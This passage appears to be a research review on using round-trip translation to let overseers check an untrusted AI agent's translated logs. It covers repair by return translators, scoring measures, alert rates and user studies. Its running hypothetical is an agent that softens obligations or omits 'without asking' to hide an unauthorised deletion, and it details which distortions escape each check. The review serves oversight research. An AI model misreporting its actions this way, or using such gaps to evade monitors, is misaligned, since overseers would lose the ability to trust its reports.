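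Heavier training hid more of the errors. Models from an earlier run, which went through every translation pair once or twice, memorised much of the English. Their return translations exposed 55% of all planted errors and only 17% of the weakened obligations.

Memorization explains part of this. Each English sentence was the correct answer for about 20 training pairs, one per language, so the model had many chances to memorize it. Manufacturers also reuse text. In one test manual, 69% of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals, and in the other, 42% did. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) describes a related problem in general translation systems, called "Directional Degeneration". Training a model to translate many languages into the same English sentences can make its translations into English substantially worse, apparently because the model learns shortcuts.

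As Oksanen had predicted before running the test, tuning increased repair most in passages close to the training text. The tuned model repaired between 71% and 73% of weakened obligations in familiar passages, depending on the training run, and between 37% and 49% in new ones. But the untuned model had repaired only 3% in new passages, so the tuned model must have learned something more general than individual sentences.

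Oksanen suggests that the model learned a convention. In 40% of the training pairs where the English contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful back-translation of the other version would have lacked it. Many of these differences were only stylistic. Where the English had "The bolts must be checked", the other version might have "Check the bolts".

Suppose, for example, that the training text has 100 English sentences with "must" and five with "should". The foreign versions of 40 of the "must" sentences lack an explicit "must", as do all five versions of the "should" sentences. If a model always writes "must" when the foreign text lacks it, it will be right 40 times out of 45. An explicit "should" in the foreign text ought to change the output, but the model has few examples from which to learn this. It therefore learns to supply the "must", and does so even when someone has deliberately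 weakened the obligation.

The study did not separate the effects of memory and convention. Neither requires the model to hide anything. A dishonest model could restore the missing content deliberately, but an honest one may give the overseer the same clean result. For example, a company might tune its return translator on old maintenance logs to get the technical vocabulary right. If those logs usually end with "The owner must be told", the translator may learn to add that sentence even when the rendering omits it.

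The direction of Oksanen's result is convincing, but the share of softened obligations that disappear from an agent's log may differ from 62%. Oksanen tested one small model on manuals from one manufacturer, and planted the errors instead of collecting real ones. The loss for weakened obligations occurred in all 24 languages, but ranged from 10 to 85 percentage points between them. Some of the planted errors were absurd, such as an instruction to transport people on the machine, and a model might be more likely to correct those than a plausible softening.

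### Reading both texts instead

Tuning had the opposite effect on the direct check. The untuned model did no better than chance, flagging 19% of the planted errors and 19% of the unmodified passages. When Oksanen added three examples to its instructions, it flagged almost everything. After training on 17,295 examples, about half of them with a planted error, it flagged 91% of the errors and 3% of the unmodified passages.

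The most plausible reason for the contrast is that training rewarded the back-translator for writing the manufacturer's English and the checker for reporting a difference from it. But their training data also differed. Oksanen removed pairs from the checker's correct examples if the English and a back-translation disagreed about a number, unit, obligation or negation. The back-translator learned from all the pairs, including those that taught it to supply a missing "must". A fairer comparison would train both on the same filtered text.

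The checker also learned particular kinds of error better than the general task of comparing two texts. In its training examples, the wrong numbers were double, half or 1.5 times the correct value. In the test, it found at least 86% of numbers that were ten times too large, but between 4% and 55% of those ten times too small, depending on the training run. It never detected "Nm" (newton metres, a unit of torque) shortened to "N". Even when it correctly flagged a unit error, its explanation often quoted the wrong values.

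A simple program made up for this weakness by comparing the numbers and units in the two texts without using a model. It caught every planted number and unit error and flagged fewer than 1% of unmodified passages. But it also flagged 38% of Oksanen's harmless edits, such as changing a decimal point to a comma or adding a thousands separator, because it couldn't match some equivalent ways of writing a number. Together, the program and the trained checker caught 97% of the errors other than removed conditions.

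These detection rates are a poor guide to how many alerts will be correct on real translations. The checker flagged 20 of 500 unmodified passages in the Finnish rake manual. Oksanen, who reads Finnish, found a real difference in only one, where the translator had left out "whenever possible". Ten of the false alerts came from "tulee", an ordinary Finnish way of expressing an obligation, which the checker took to mean "should". The other nine came from sentences that expressed an English negation in some other way.

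The false alarm rate matters to an overseer as much as the high detection rate. Suppose an agent's log has 500 entries and the agent softened five obligations when translating it. If the checker performed as it did in these tests, it would probably find all five and also raise about 19 false alerts. An overseer who cannot read the log's language would be unable to tell which of the 24 alerts were real. They could pay a translator to check those entries instead of all 500, but the translator would spend most of that time on false alarms.

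### Which distortions are likely to come back visible

Number errors are the most likely to stay visible. The untuned back-translator exposed 97% of them and the tuned one 93%, and most remained visible even with the overtrained models. This is probably because a number is hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. A machine could need servicing after 30 hours or 300, so the translator has to copy the number from the text. In one of the Czech examples from Agrawal and colleagues, the Czech translation had a singer returning to music "in the year 22" instead of "at the age of 22", and the back-translation kept the error. If the agent changes "The backup failed twice" to "once" in its translation, an honest return translator will probably expose the error.

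Units are easier to guess, since a tightening torque is nearly always in newton metres, and tuning reduced detection of unit errors from 100% to 88%. Detection of removed negations fell further, from 85% to 66%. Detection of opposite words was only 70% even before tuning, but that figure may partly reflect Oksanen's counting method. The program looked for particular English words, so it could class a back-translation that used a different expression as garbled.

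Most omissions seem to remain visible after the return translation. Oksanen saw the missing condition in all 19 examples, and *AskQE* (2025) reports that about 87% of omissions and 90% of alterations stayed identifiable after back-translation. A return translator can restore a missing phrase only if the translation or its own training suggests what the phrase was.

Repair restores what such texts usually contain, so it should hide distortions of routine content more often than distortions of unusual content. The check should therefore work fairly well for the most important words in the log entry. An honest translator would have no reason to add "without asking" to "I tidied the old files", because agents do not usually delete files without permission and then record the fact. That omission should show up in the comparison. "Tidied" will probably come back as tidying too, though Oksanen did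 not test euphemisms. An error in the duty to tell the owner is much more likely to be repaired and so missed, because "must" is the expected word there.

The same tendency could also cause false alarms about honest translations. If the agent accurately translates an entry that records something strange, the return translator may turn it into something more ordinary. The overseer might then blame the agent for the change.

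An overseer can test a return translator for the worst kind of repair before relying on it. They switch off any randomness in its output, give it "The owner must be told" and "The owner should be told" separately, and compare the results. They don't need to know the log's language to see whether the results are identical. If they are, the check cannot detect this softening. Different results are less informative, because the translator might have changed some other word, and it might still restore the "must" in a longer entry where the surrounding sentences make an obligation seem more likely.

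## The comparison: what scores and automatic judges notice

Even if the return translator faithfully keeps "should", the program or AI judge that compares the two texts for the overseer still has to detect the word. Whether it does depends largely on how it measures their similarity.

Suppose the log entry ends with "The owner must be told" (English stands in for the log's language here). One possible back-translation, "The owner should be told", accurately reflects a translation that softened the sentence. Another, "The owner has to be informed", comes from a faithful translation and only changes the wording. A useful measure would rate the second as closer to the original, but common measures often rate the first as closer or barely separate the two.

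| Measure | "The owner should be told" (softened) | "The owner has to be informed" (faithful) |
|---|---|---|
| Words also found in the original | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| chrF, out of 100 | About 57 | About 42 |
| Embedding similarity | Probably very high | Probably very high |
| AI judge | Depends on the instructions | Should be full marks |
| Questions answered from both texts | Depends on the questions | Same answers, perhaps in other words |

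### Word overlap

BLEU, long a standard score for machine translation, looks for runs of one to four words that occur in both texts. If *p*₁ is the share of single words in the back-translation that also occur in the original, *p*₂ the share of two-word runs, and so on, then

BLEU = *k* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *k* is a penalty for a back-translation that is too short. For "The owner should be told", *p*₁ is 4/5 and *p*₂ is 2/4, but *p*₃ is 0 because every three-word run contains "should". The whole score is therefore 0. The faithful rewording also scores 0. Programs that score single sentences avoid this by adjusting the counts slightly, but they still have very little to work with.

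Long texts have the opposite problem. If a back-translation of a 500-word log matches the original except for one "should", its BLEU score is about 99.5 out of 100. An overseer who scores the whole log at once would need an extremely strict threshold to catch the difference.

chrF compares runs of one to six letters, so it gives partial credit for similar words. It still ranks the two back-translations in the wrong order, because "should be told" shares more letters with "must be told" than "has to be informed" does. This is worse than a merely imprecise score. Any tolerance loose enough to accept the faithful rewording would also accept the softening.

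Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) describe a similar problem on a larger scale in *Distinguishing lexical deviation from semantic resilience in LLM-based round-trip translation*. They sent 200 English passages through ten round trips each, using four translation systems. The translated passages stayed fluent and kept many of the original words but lost meaning, which they call a "surface fidelity trap".

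### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If *u* and *v* are the embeddings of the original and the back-translation, a program can measure their closeness by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so 1 minus the cosine can serve as the distance *d*.

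*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives an example of why comparing embeddings can work better than counting matching words. "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" was translated into German and came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". The meaning survived, but the sentence scored only 14.99 out of 100 on BLEU, a word-matching score, ranking 1,947th out of 1,997. SBERT, an embedding score, gave it 98.07.

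However, that score of 98.07 ranked only 1,001st, so about half of the sentences scored higher. When ordinary round trips cluster within two points of the maximum, a translation that weakens "must" to "should" is hard to distinguish by its score. The two words also tend to have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences.

Embeddings do better when the same words change places. Moon and colleagues tested the measures on pairs of sentences with nearly identical wording. In one pair, the first sentence places Southport Tower at the end of the Macleod Trail, and the second swaps the two names. Out of 8,000 pairs, BLEU ranked this one 2,942nd for similarity, while BERTScore, which uses embeddings, ranked it 7,505th. An overseer would want that sensitivity if a translation blamed the wrong agent for a deletion. Over the whole set, though, BERTScore was only moderately better than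 BLEU at separating true paraphrases from false ones.

### A language model as judge

A language model can read both texts and follow instructions about which differences matter. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) used three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to judge texts translated from English into 29 languages and back. The judges compared each back-translation with the original and gave a score from 1 to 5. A 5 meant the key meaning had survived completely, a 4 allowed for "minor loss of detail or nuance", and a 3 meant something substantive had been lost.

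A judge could reasonably give "The owner should be told" a 3 or a 4. It might even give a 5, because it is also instructed not to penalise differences in wording or register. Clef, the judge in Oksanen's experiment with farm-machinery manuals, usually treated "must" and "should" as equivalent. A judge for an agent's log would at least need an explicit instruction that weakening an obligation counts as an error.

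Burkert and colleagues checked their judges against three professional linguists on 300 round trips. The average judge score and the average human score correlated at 0.78, and the judges agreed with each other more than the linguists did. This is good evidence that such judges can tell poor round trips from good ones. But the two averages differed by 0.69 points on a typical item, and a softening might lower the score by not much more than that.

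For nearly every sentence, Burkert and colleagues also gave the judges a note, written beforehand, on which meaning had to be preserved. An overseer who can't read the log couldn't easily provide such notes. The comparison was also in English, partly because AI judges are less consistent in other languages, especially those with little written material. An overseer's judge would have to work in the log's language.

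When Burkert and colleagues looked for sentences that are hard to translate, translations of those that depended on the force of words like "must" scored near the maximum. Either current models translate such words well or the judges overlook changes in their force. If the models do translate them well, a weakened obligation would stand out from ordinary translation errors and deserve attention whenever a judge catches it.

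Losing track of who did what was much more common. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed". This happened mainly in passages with two people of the same gender, where the reader has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Writing "the old files were deleted" without saying who deleted them is the same kind of change. In a log that mentions several agents, an overseer would have trouble telling whether such a change was deliberate or an honest translator's mistake.

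### Questions answered from both texts

*AskQE* replaces the overall judgement with a set of specific questions. It was designed for English speakers who need to decide whether a translation is good enough to share, and it works as follows:

1. A language model lists simple facts that follow from the original, and a second program discards any that contradict it. About three facts per sentence remain.
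2. Another model, Llama-3 70B, uses the original and these facts to write questions, usually three or four.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama-3 answers every question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation.
5. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

With *N* questions, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ as the two answers to question *i*, the score is

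(1/*N*) × Σ *D*(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ),

where *D* is a similarity measure such as word overlap. *D* therefore has the same weaknesses as before, but it applies them to short answers in which one changed word matters more.

Whether the comparison catches the softened sentence depends on the questions. "Who must be told?" gets the answer "the owner" from both texts, so it doesn't reveal the change. "Is telling the owner compulsory?" should get "yes" from the original and "no" from the back-translation. In the tests on health information about COVID-19, nearly half of the questions were about a quantity or a definition. That suited the material, but similar questions about a log could easily miss a weakened duty.

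The method clearly distinguished planted spelling mistakes from planted changes of meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, translations with a spelling mistake averaged 0.815 and those with an altered meaning averaged 0.496. The method had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small". This was partly deliberate, since the test counted such changes as minor errors that should lower the score only slightly. But for an overseer worried about softening, these may be the errors that most need catching.

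Translations with real errors were much harder to separate from those without. In a set of biomedical translations that professionals had graded, those without errors averaged 0.736 and those with critical errors averaged 0.688. When a program used the scores to accept or reject each translation, it agreed with the professionals' grades 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% when it used an embedding score on the same back-translations.

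That 75.75% accuracy is only slightly higher than the 74.19% achieved by a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed. Translations had only 3.4 questions on average, so the cruder rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Most of the translations were evidently acceptable, so a check could score well while catching very few bad ones.

*AskQE* also assumes that a good return translator is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add new ones, making the check too cautious. Oksanen's tuned return translator is a clear counterexample, because it hid errors by restoring most of the weakened obligations.

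### Whether round-trip scores track translation quality

Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether a good round trip indicates a good translation. Harold Somers argued in *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* (2005) that it does not. He compared BLEU scores for round trips with those for the outward translations and found almost no correlation. In one of his examples, software translated "tit for tat" into meaningless Portuguese and then back into a perfect "tit for tat".

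The example is hard to dispute, but the correlation was weaker evidence because BLEU gives lower scores to accurate rewording. Moon and colleagues point out that in a 2010 study, human scores for the round trips did correlate with human scores for the outward translations. They therefore repeated the comparison with embeddings, using systems from a 2019 translation competition and Google Translate as the return translator.

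BERTScore, which compares embeddings, matched human ratings much better than BLEU did. For 22 English-to-German systems, the average BERTScore of a system's round trips correlated at 0.951 with human ratings of its translations, compared with 0.797 for BLEU. Results varied by language, and across eight languages the average correlation for translations out of English was 0.654 with BERTScore and 0.221 with BLEU.

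Agreement on single sentences was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, round-trip BERTScore averaged 0.268 for translations out of English and 0.118 for translations into English. Single sentences are hard to score even with a human translation for comparison, since chrF reached only 0.449 and 0.272 when it had one. But an overseer reading a log in English depends on translation into English, where the round-trip scores did worse.

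The correlations also tended to fall towards zero, or below it, when Moon and colleagues compared only the best systems. Much of the original agreement therefore came from the difference between good and bad systems. That matters because an overseer is more likely to check a capable model than a poor one.

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) blamed the earlier failures on copying. Older statistical systems often left words untranslated, so a round trip could look perfect even when the translation was useless. Neural systems lack this copying mechanism, and Zhuo and colleagues found that round trips through them could predict the quality of the outward translation.

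Copying probably explains part of the change, but Moon and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. For English to German, round-trip BLEU scores did track human ratings better for neural systems than for older ones. But for English to Czech, the correlation was 0.261 for the older systems and −0.625 for the neural ones, so neural systems with higher round-trip scores tended to get lower human ratings. Each of these correlations is unstable because it is based on only 11 to 22 systems. Return translations can also hide errors without copying. Moon and colleagues suspected that their weaker return translators restored missing words, as when "Kim Jong Un" is shortened to "Kim" and the return translation gives the full name again.

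Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) make the strongest recent claim in favour of round trips in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. In their benchmark, Lost in Translation, an AI judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. They ranked six model versions by how many of their round trips scored at least 80. The ranking correlated at 0.94 with one from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers.

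With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A random ordering would match at least that closely in 6 cases out of 720, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the six versions came from only three model families, each with and without extended reasoning, and LMArena users were judging general answers in their own languages, not checking translations for missing content.

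The pass mark of 80 was sensible for ranking models, but it would be dangerous for an overseer to use. The agent's rendering of its log entry contained four important errors. If the judge rated each of them major, it would deduct 20 points in total and the entry would pass. The entry would fail only if the judge rated at least one of them critical or found another error.

Skorobogat and colleagues also tested sentences that should be difficult for round trips, including idioms and words with several meanings. On inspecting the results, they found that the stronger models often reproduced an awkward translation instead of fixing it, apparently because the instructions asked for faithfulness. This is encouraging, though they give no count. Oksanen's tuned model, by contrast, made repairs despite similar instructions. The models or their training may explain the difference, but the errors also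 differed. An awkward phrase gives the return translator something unusual to copy, while "The owner should be told" is ordinary English.

### Why ranking systems is easier than catching one sentence

A system's average score can be reliable even when each individual score is mostly noise. Suppose that scores for honest round trips vary by about 10 points from sentence to sentence, and that one system is truly 2 points better than another. That difference is too small to detect from a single sentence. Over 2,000 sentences, the variation in the average shrinks to about 10/√2,000, or 0.2 points, so the 2-point difference is easy to detect.

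An overseer can't use the average in the same way, because a dishonest translator doesn't need to distort every sentence. Suppose the agent softens five entries out of 500, and each softening lowers that entry's score by 10 points. The log's average falls by only 0.1 points, so the agent could have the best average of any available translator even if it misreported the only five entries that mattered.

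This also explains how Somers's example and the high correlations can both be right. If errors like "tit for tat" affect all systems at a similar rate, they hardly change the ranking. Burkert and colleagues, who use round trips themselves, acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out. That is tolerable in a benchmark, where a few such sentences make little difference, but in a check on a single log entry it may hide the deletion.

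### A test in the original's language

Most of these studies start from English and compare English with English. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) came closer to an overseer's situation. Three models translated Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. GPT-5.5 then translated a sample of 3,000 passages back into Pali, with instructions not to reconstruct the source, which it had not seen. A program compared the original Pali with the back-translation using chrF.

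A panel of three AI models had found major errors in 207 of the 3,000 translations. The chrF distance separated these translations from the rest fairly well, with an AUC of 0.824: a randomly chosen translation with a major error had a greater distance than a randomly chosen one without about 82% of the time. If a scholar reviewed the 600 passages with the greatest distances, they would find 139 of the 207 translations with major errors, or 67.1%. The other 461 passages would contain only minor errors or none.

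So even a crude comparison of letters, made in the original's language, can find many serious errors. But Metzger had deliberately filled the sample with risky translations, which made errors more common and probably easier to find. Major errors appeared in 6.9% of the sample, compared with an estimated 2.9% of all the translations. If errors were that much rarer but the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 11% of the flagged passages would contain a major error, instead of 23%.

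Back-translation also added little to simpler warning signs. Metzger calculated another score from how unusual the Pali was and how far a translation differed from those by the other two models. The top 600 by this score included 147 of the major errors, among them 128 of the 139 found by back-translation. Both methods may largely have picked out difficult passages. This would help a scholar, since honest translators make more mistakes in difficult text, but it would be less useful to an overseer, because a dishonest agent might soften a short, simple sentence about deleting files.

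A direct check did much better, raising the AUC to 0.970 when GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the English against the Pali without back-translation. That figure overstates their performance, because the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors. Against Metzger's own labels for 500 passages, their AUC was 0.924. A weaker panel, mostly models that had done the translating, had an AUC of 0.789 on those passages, so the advantage depends heavily on having a strong judge.

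### How many alerts are real

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common distortions are. Suppose a check raises an alert for 87% of distorted passages, the share of planted errors that Oksanen's untuned return translator exposed when removed conditions are left out. Suppose it also raises an alert for 24% of untouched passages, and that 1% of all passages are distorted. For 10,000 passages, the result would be:

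| | Passages | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted | 100 | 87 |
| Untouched | 9,900 | 2,376 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,463 |

Only 87 of the 2,463 alerts are real, or about 3.5%. In general, if *p* is the share of passages that are distorted, *h* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of untouched passages that it flags by mistake, the share of real alerts is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

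Even if the check caught all 100 distorted passages, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 4%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 24% to 3% would raise that share to about 23%, with detection still at 87%. For half of the alerts to be real, the check could flag no more than about 0.9% of untouched passages.

The check still has some value even though only 3.5% of its alerts are correct. A flagged passage is about three and a half times as likely to be distorted as the average passage, and an unflagged passage has less than a 0.2% chance of being distorted. If the overseer can pay a bilingual reader to review the 2,463 flagged passages instead of all 10,000, the check cuts the reading by about three quarters but misses 13 distortions. If the overseer must act on the alerts alone, about 27 out of every 28 accusations against the agent will be wrong.

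The 1% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for an untrusted model. If 10% of passages were distorted, about 29% of the alerts would be real, but if only 0.1% were distorted, less than 0.4% would be. A dishonest agent that distorts very little is difficult to catch because there are fewer distortions to find and the overseer has less reason to believe each alert.

### Choosing a tolerance

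The overseer controls false alarms mainly through the tolerance, *e*, and Metzger's results give an idea of how many more errors are missed when false alarms are reduced. Reviewing the worst 20% of passages found 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the reviewed passages contained a major error. Reviewing only the worst 10% raised that share to 32% but found only 46.4% of the major errors.

Softening makes it especially difficult to choose how much loss to tolerate, because honest round trips also contain many small changes. Four strong models averaged between 4.33 and 4.51 out of 5 on Burkert and colleagues' full set of sentences, many of which were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary translation lost about half a point or more on average. A judge might deduct one point for turning "must" into "should". An overseer who tolerates a one-point loss would then accept the softening, while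 one who tolerates less would also reject many honest translations.

The overseer can set *e* by having a trusted translator make round trips with similar text and measuring the distances. The overseer might then choose the value that 95% of these round trips stay within, which limits false alarms to about 5%. This doesn't guarantee that the check will catch anything, since most softenings will pass if their distances also fall within *e*. The overseer can estimate how many would pass by planting errors in the same texts.

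A more sensitive measure could reduce both false alarms and missed distortions, but a measure that scores higher on general translation tests isn't necessarily more sensitive. Kopanov and Atanasova found that xCOMET, a neural network trained to grade translations, penalised legitimate rewording too much and critical changes in legal texts too little. A measure with these faults makes both kinds of error more common, and no choice of *e* can correct that.

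The overseer can instead ask for separate results on what matters most. A judge could report every change in obligation, number, negation or the person responsible, and ignore other changes. "Has to be informed" would then pass without any allowance for rewording, while "should be told" would count as a changed obligation. The judge would still have to recognise the change, and Clef's failure with these words is a reason to test the judge on planted examples first.

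Recording the direction of each change would also help, because a single distance leaves it out. An honest translator with no bias should turn "should" into "must" about as often as "must" into "should", if the log gives equal opportunity for both. If such a translator changed the strength of ten obligations, the probability that nine or more became weaker would be about 1%. That result would be a reason to investigate even if every entry had passed on its own, though the cause could still be a habit from training.

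## The human reader: how people use a back-translation

An overseer could also have a person compare the source with the back-translation. Several experiments have tested how people use back-translations, though none was about overseeing an AI model. Back-translation made one group of users more confident without improving their translations, but it helped a group of physicians catch dangerous errors.

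### Writing into an unknown language

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied people who had to produce a message in a language they did not know, for example to book a hotel room. The participants wrote in English, and software translated the message into Czech or Estonian. To help them, they could get a back-translation, an estimate of the translation's quality, and paraphrases of their own English. Oksanen, who reviews the experiment, reports 52 users. Back-translation made participants more confident in their translations but did not improve them.

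The writers' extra confidence may have been justified if the software had translated most messages well. They also had few ways to act on a bad back-translation, because they could reword their English but not correct the Czech. The result is still a warning that an overseer might feel reassured by a back-translation that has done nothing to improve the translation.

### Deciding what to give a patient

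Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google Translate's Chinese translations. For each sentence, the physicians said whether they would give the translation to a patient who could read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

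All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 35 of them judged the same sentences again with a back-translation, also by Google Translate, and the other 30 did so with a quality label. A program chose the label from three options, ranging from "consistent with the source" to missing significant parts of it. Three bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate and how much clinical risk each carried.

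The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision adds the physician's confidence divided by 5 and a wrong one subtracts it, so a confident mistake lowers the score more than a hesitant one. The scores, apparently percentages of the maximum, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels but barely changed with back-translation, from 7.9 to 8.6.

Back-translation did much better on the translations that could harm a patient. The table gives the share of physicians who made the right decision on five of the sentences.

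| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting epilepsy drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| The cause of a fainting spell | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Errors in the quality labels help to explain this. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, the program labelled two as consistent with the source. A physician who sees that label has nothing else to judge the translation by, whereas a strange statement about a knee in a back-translation gives the physician a specific reason to stop.

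Some of the back-translation group's advantage may have come from general suspicion, since a reader who rejects every translation also catches every error. The group with quality labels scored better on adequate translations, so the back-translation group must have rejected more of them or accepted them with less confidence. Errors in the back-translations could have caused this by making adequate Chinese translations look wrong. When Mehandru and colleagues asked the physicians afterwards how confident they would be using their system at work, the back-translation group averaged 1.6 out of 5 and the quality-label group averaged 2.6.

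Suspicion was also unusually useful in this experiment because 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. Mehandru and colleagues had deliberately chosen sentences likely to go wrong. In practice, the benefit depends on the language. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* reports errors that could affect patients in 52% of AI-translated Chinese sections but only 7% of Spanish ones, so a suspicious reader would raise many more false alarms about the Spanish. Even professional translators made such errors in 20% of the Chinese sections.

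### Comparing texts or receiving a verdict

A back-translation leaves the reader to find the differences, while a quality label delivers a verdict. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared two aids of each type. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine that a neighbour who spoke only Spanish needed official guidance about COVID-19. The participants saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share or needed a bilingual's review. They decided once without help and again with one of four aids:

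- a back-translation by Google Translate;
- a table of questions, made with *AskQE*, with answers from the original and from the back-translation, coloured to show whether they matched;
- highlights on the Spanish words that a program considered wrong;
- a short written assessment of the translation by a language model, Llama-3 70B.

Ki and colleagues excluded one participant who failed both attention checks, which left 18 in each group. Five bilinguals had judged the translations beforehand, and the final set contained ten safe and ten unsafe translations.

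| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Right decisions changed to wrong | Unsafe translations caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 62.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 68.7% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 54.6% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 68.1% |

Back-translation produced the largest gain, 11.3 percentage points, while the question table led to the highest final accuracy. The difference between these two groups' final scores could easily be due to chance, as could the small gain from highlights. People who compared texts improved about twice as much as people who received a verdict, and verdicts also led more people to abandon correct decisions. Participants did not seem to notice this, and rated the written explanations and back-translation equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

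The highlights were flawed because they marked words in a language the participants could not read, and one participant called them useless for that reason. The question table directed attention to particular facts. A participant who used it mentioned noticing that one answer had "mild" where the other had "severe", which is the kind of difference an overseer would want to notice in a softened log entry.

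### How much people over-rely on a back-translation

Ki and colleagues define over-reliance as changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the aid. Back-translation had the lowest rate of the four aids, at 7.2% of all decisions. But the measure leaves out people who were wrong at the start and stayed wrong, and it counts mistakes about safe and unsafe translations together. For an overseer, the most dangerous outcome is accepting a bad translation after seeing the back-translation.

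The detailed counts allow a closer look. The back-translation group made 180 decisions about unsafe translations:

| Decision without help | Decision with back-translation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | 75 |
| Rejected | Accepted | 16 |
| Accepted | Rejected | 37 |
| Accepted | Accepted | 52 |

With back-translation, the participants still accepted an unsafe translation 68 times out of 180 (38%). It led them to correct 37 of their 89 initial mistakes, but also to reverse 16 of their 91 correct decisions.

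Repairs by the return translator probably explain only a minority of the 68. The unsafe translations came from the same collection of planted errors as the *AskQE* tests, in which about nine in ten alterations and omissions could still be identified after back-translation. If that also held for these ten translations, most of the participants who accepted a bad one had a visible difference in front of them and either missed it or thought it unimportant. A few of the cases were debatable, since on average one in five of the bilingual judges disagreed that these translations were unsafe.

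The experiment provides little evidence about softening and omission. Six of the ten unsafe translations contained an altered fact, two an omission, one an addition and one a change of intensity. People may well be worse at noticing a missing phrase such as "without asking" than a wrong fact.

### Readers who know only the language of the translation

In both decision experiments, the participants could read the original. An overseer with a log in a foreign language is closer to the position of the neighbour or the patient. Ki and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that back-translation "would no longer be a suitable feedback" for people who read only the translation.

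In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such readers without offering them a back-translation. At a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find a lost item. Each visitor read four of her messages in Spanish and English and chose which of two pictures matched each message. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two were wrong. About 14% of the visitors knew no Spanish, 78% knew some, and 8% knew it well.

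Some errors produced odd English, such as "the children's bros in the library room". Others produced a plausible sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, the Spanish for "there were several small screens" became "There were several girls in glasses", and one of the pictures showed a girl in glasses. Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all kinds of error. Those who knew some Spanish noticed the odd English but not the plausible mistakes, and those who knew none noticed neither. When a plausible mistake pointed to the wrong picture, visitors without good Spanish chose correctly much less often, but errors did not significantly affect people's confidence.

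Xiao and colleagues conclude that these visitors relied on bad translations because they could not judge them, rather than because they thought they were right. The visitors' accounts of their strategies support this, although they also had little choice, since the task made them pick a picture and did not let them ask for a better translation. After a mistranslation had led them to a wrong answer, visitors were more likely to say that they had compared the English with the Spanish, but the comparison did not help those who lacked good Spanish.

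In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 participants heard French sentences, read machine translations into English, and chose which sentences to send to a professional for a better translation. A separate program then answered a question about the passage. Participants earned points if its answer was right, but each sentence they sent reduced the reward. Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French learned to choose better, while those with basic French did not and tended to send more sentences instead.

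Highlighting suspected errors raised the share of correct answers from 65% to 70% but lowered the average final score from 46.9 to 38.5, because people often sent whatever the program had marked. Han and colleagues treat this as over-reliance. An overseer might disagree, since paying a translator to check one harmless log entry is a much smaller loss than missing an unauthorised deletion. The highlighting program also worked from a correct English transcript of the passage, which an overseer would not have.

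### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things. Zouhar and colleagues tested whether people ended up with a better translation. A back-translation can help with that only if the writer finds a better way to phrase the original. The physicians and the neighbours only had to accept or reject what they saw. A back-translation is better suited to that task, because it requires recognising a problem but not fixing it.

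Risk affects how people respond to a doubtful back-translation. A strange sentence about a hotel booking may seem good enough, but a physician who sees one about antibiotics has a strong reason to withhold the translation. The type of error also matters. The physicians did well on translations that could seriously harm a patient and badly on the one in the table with a mild risk. The museum visitors had the most trouble with errors that still produced fluent English in the back-translation.

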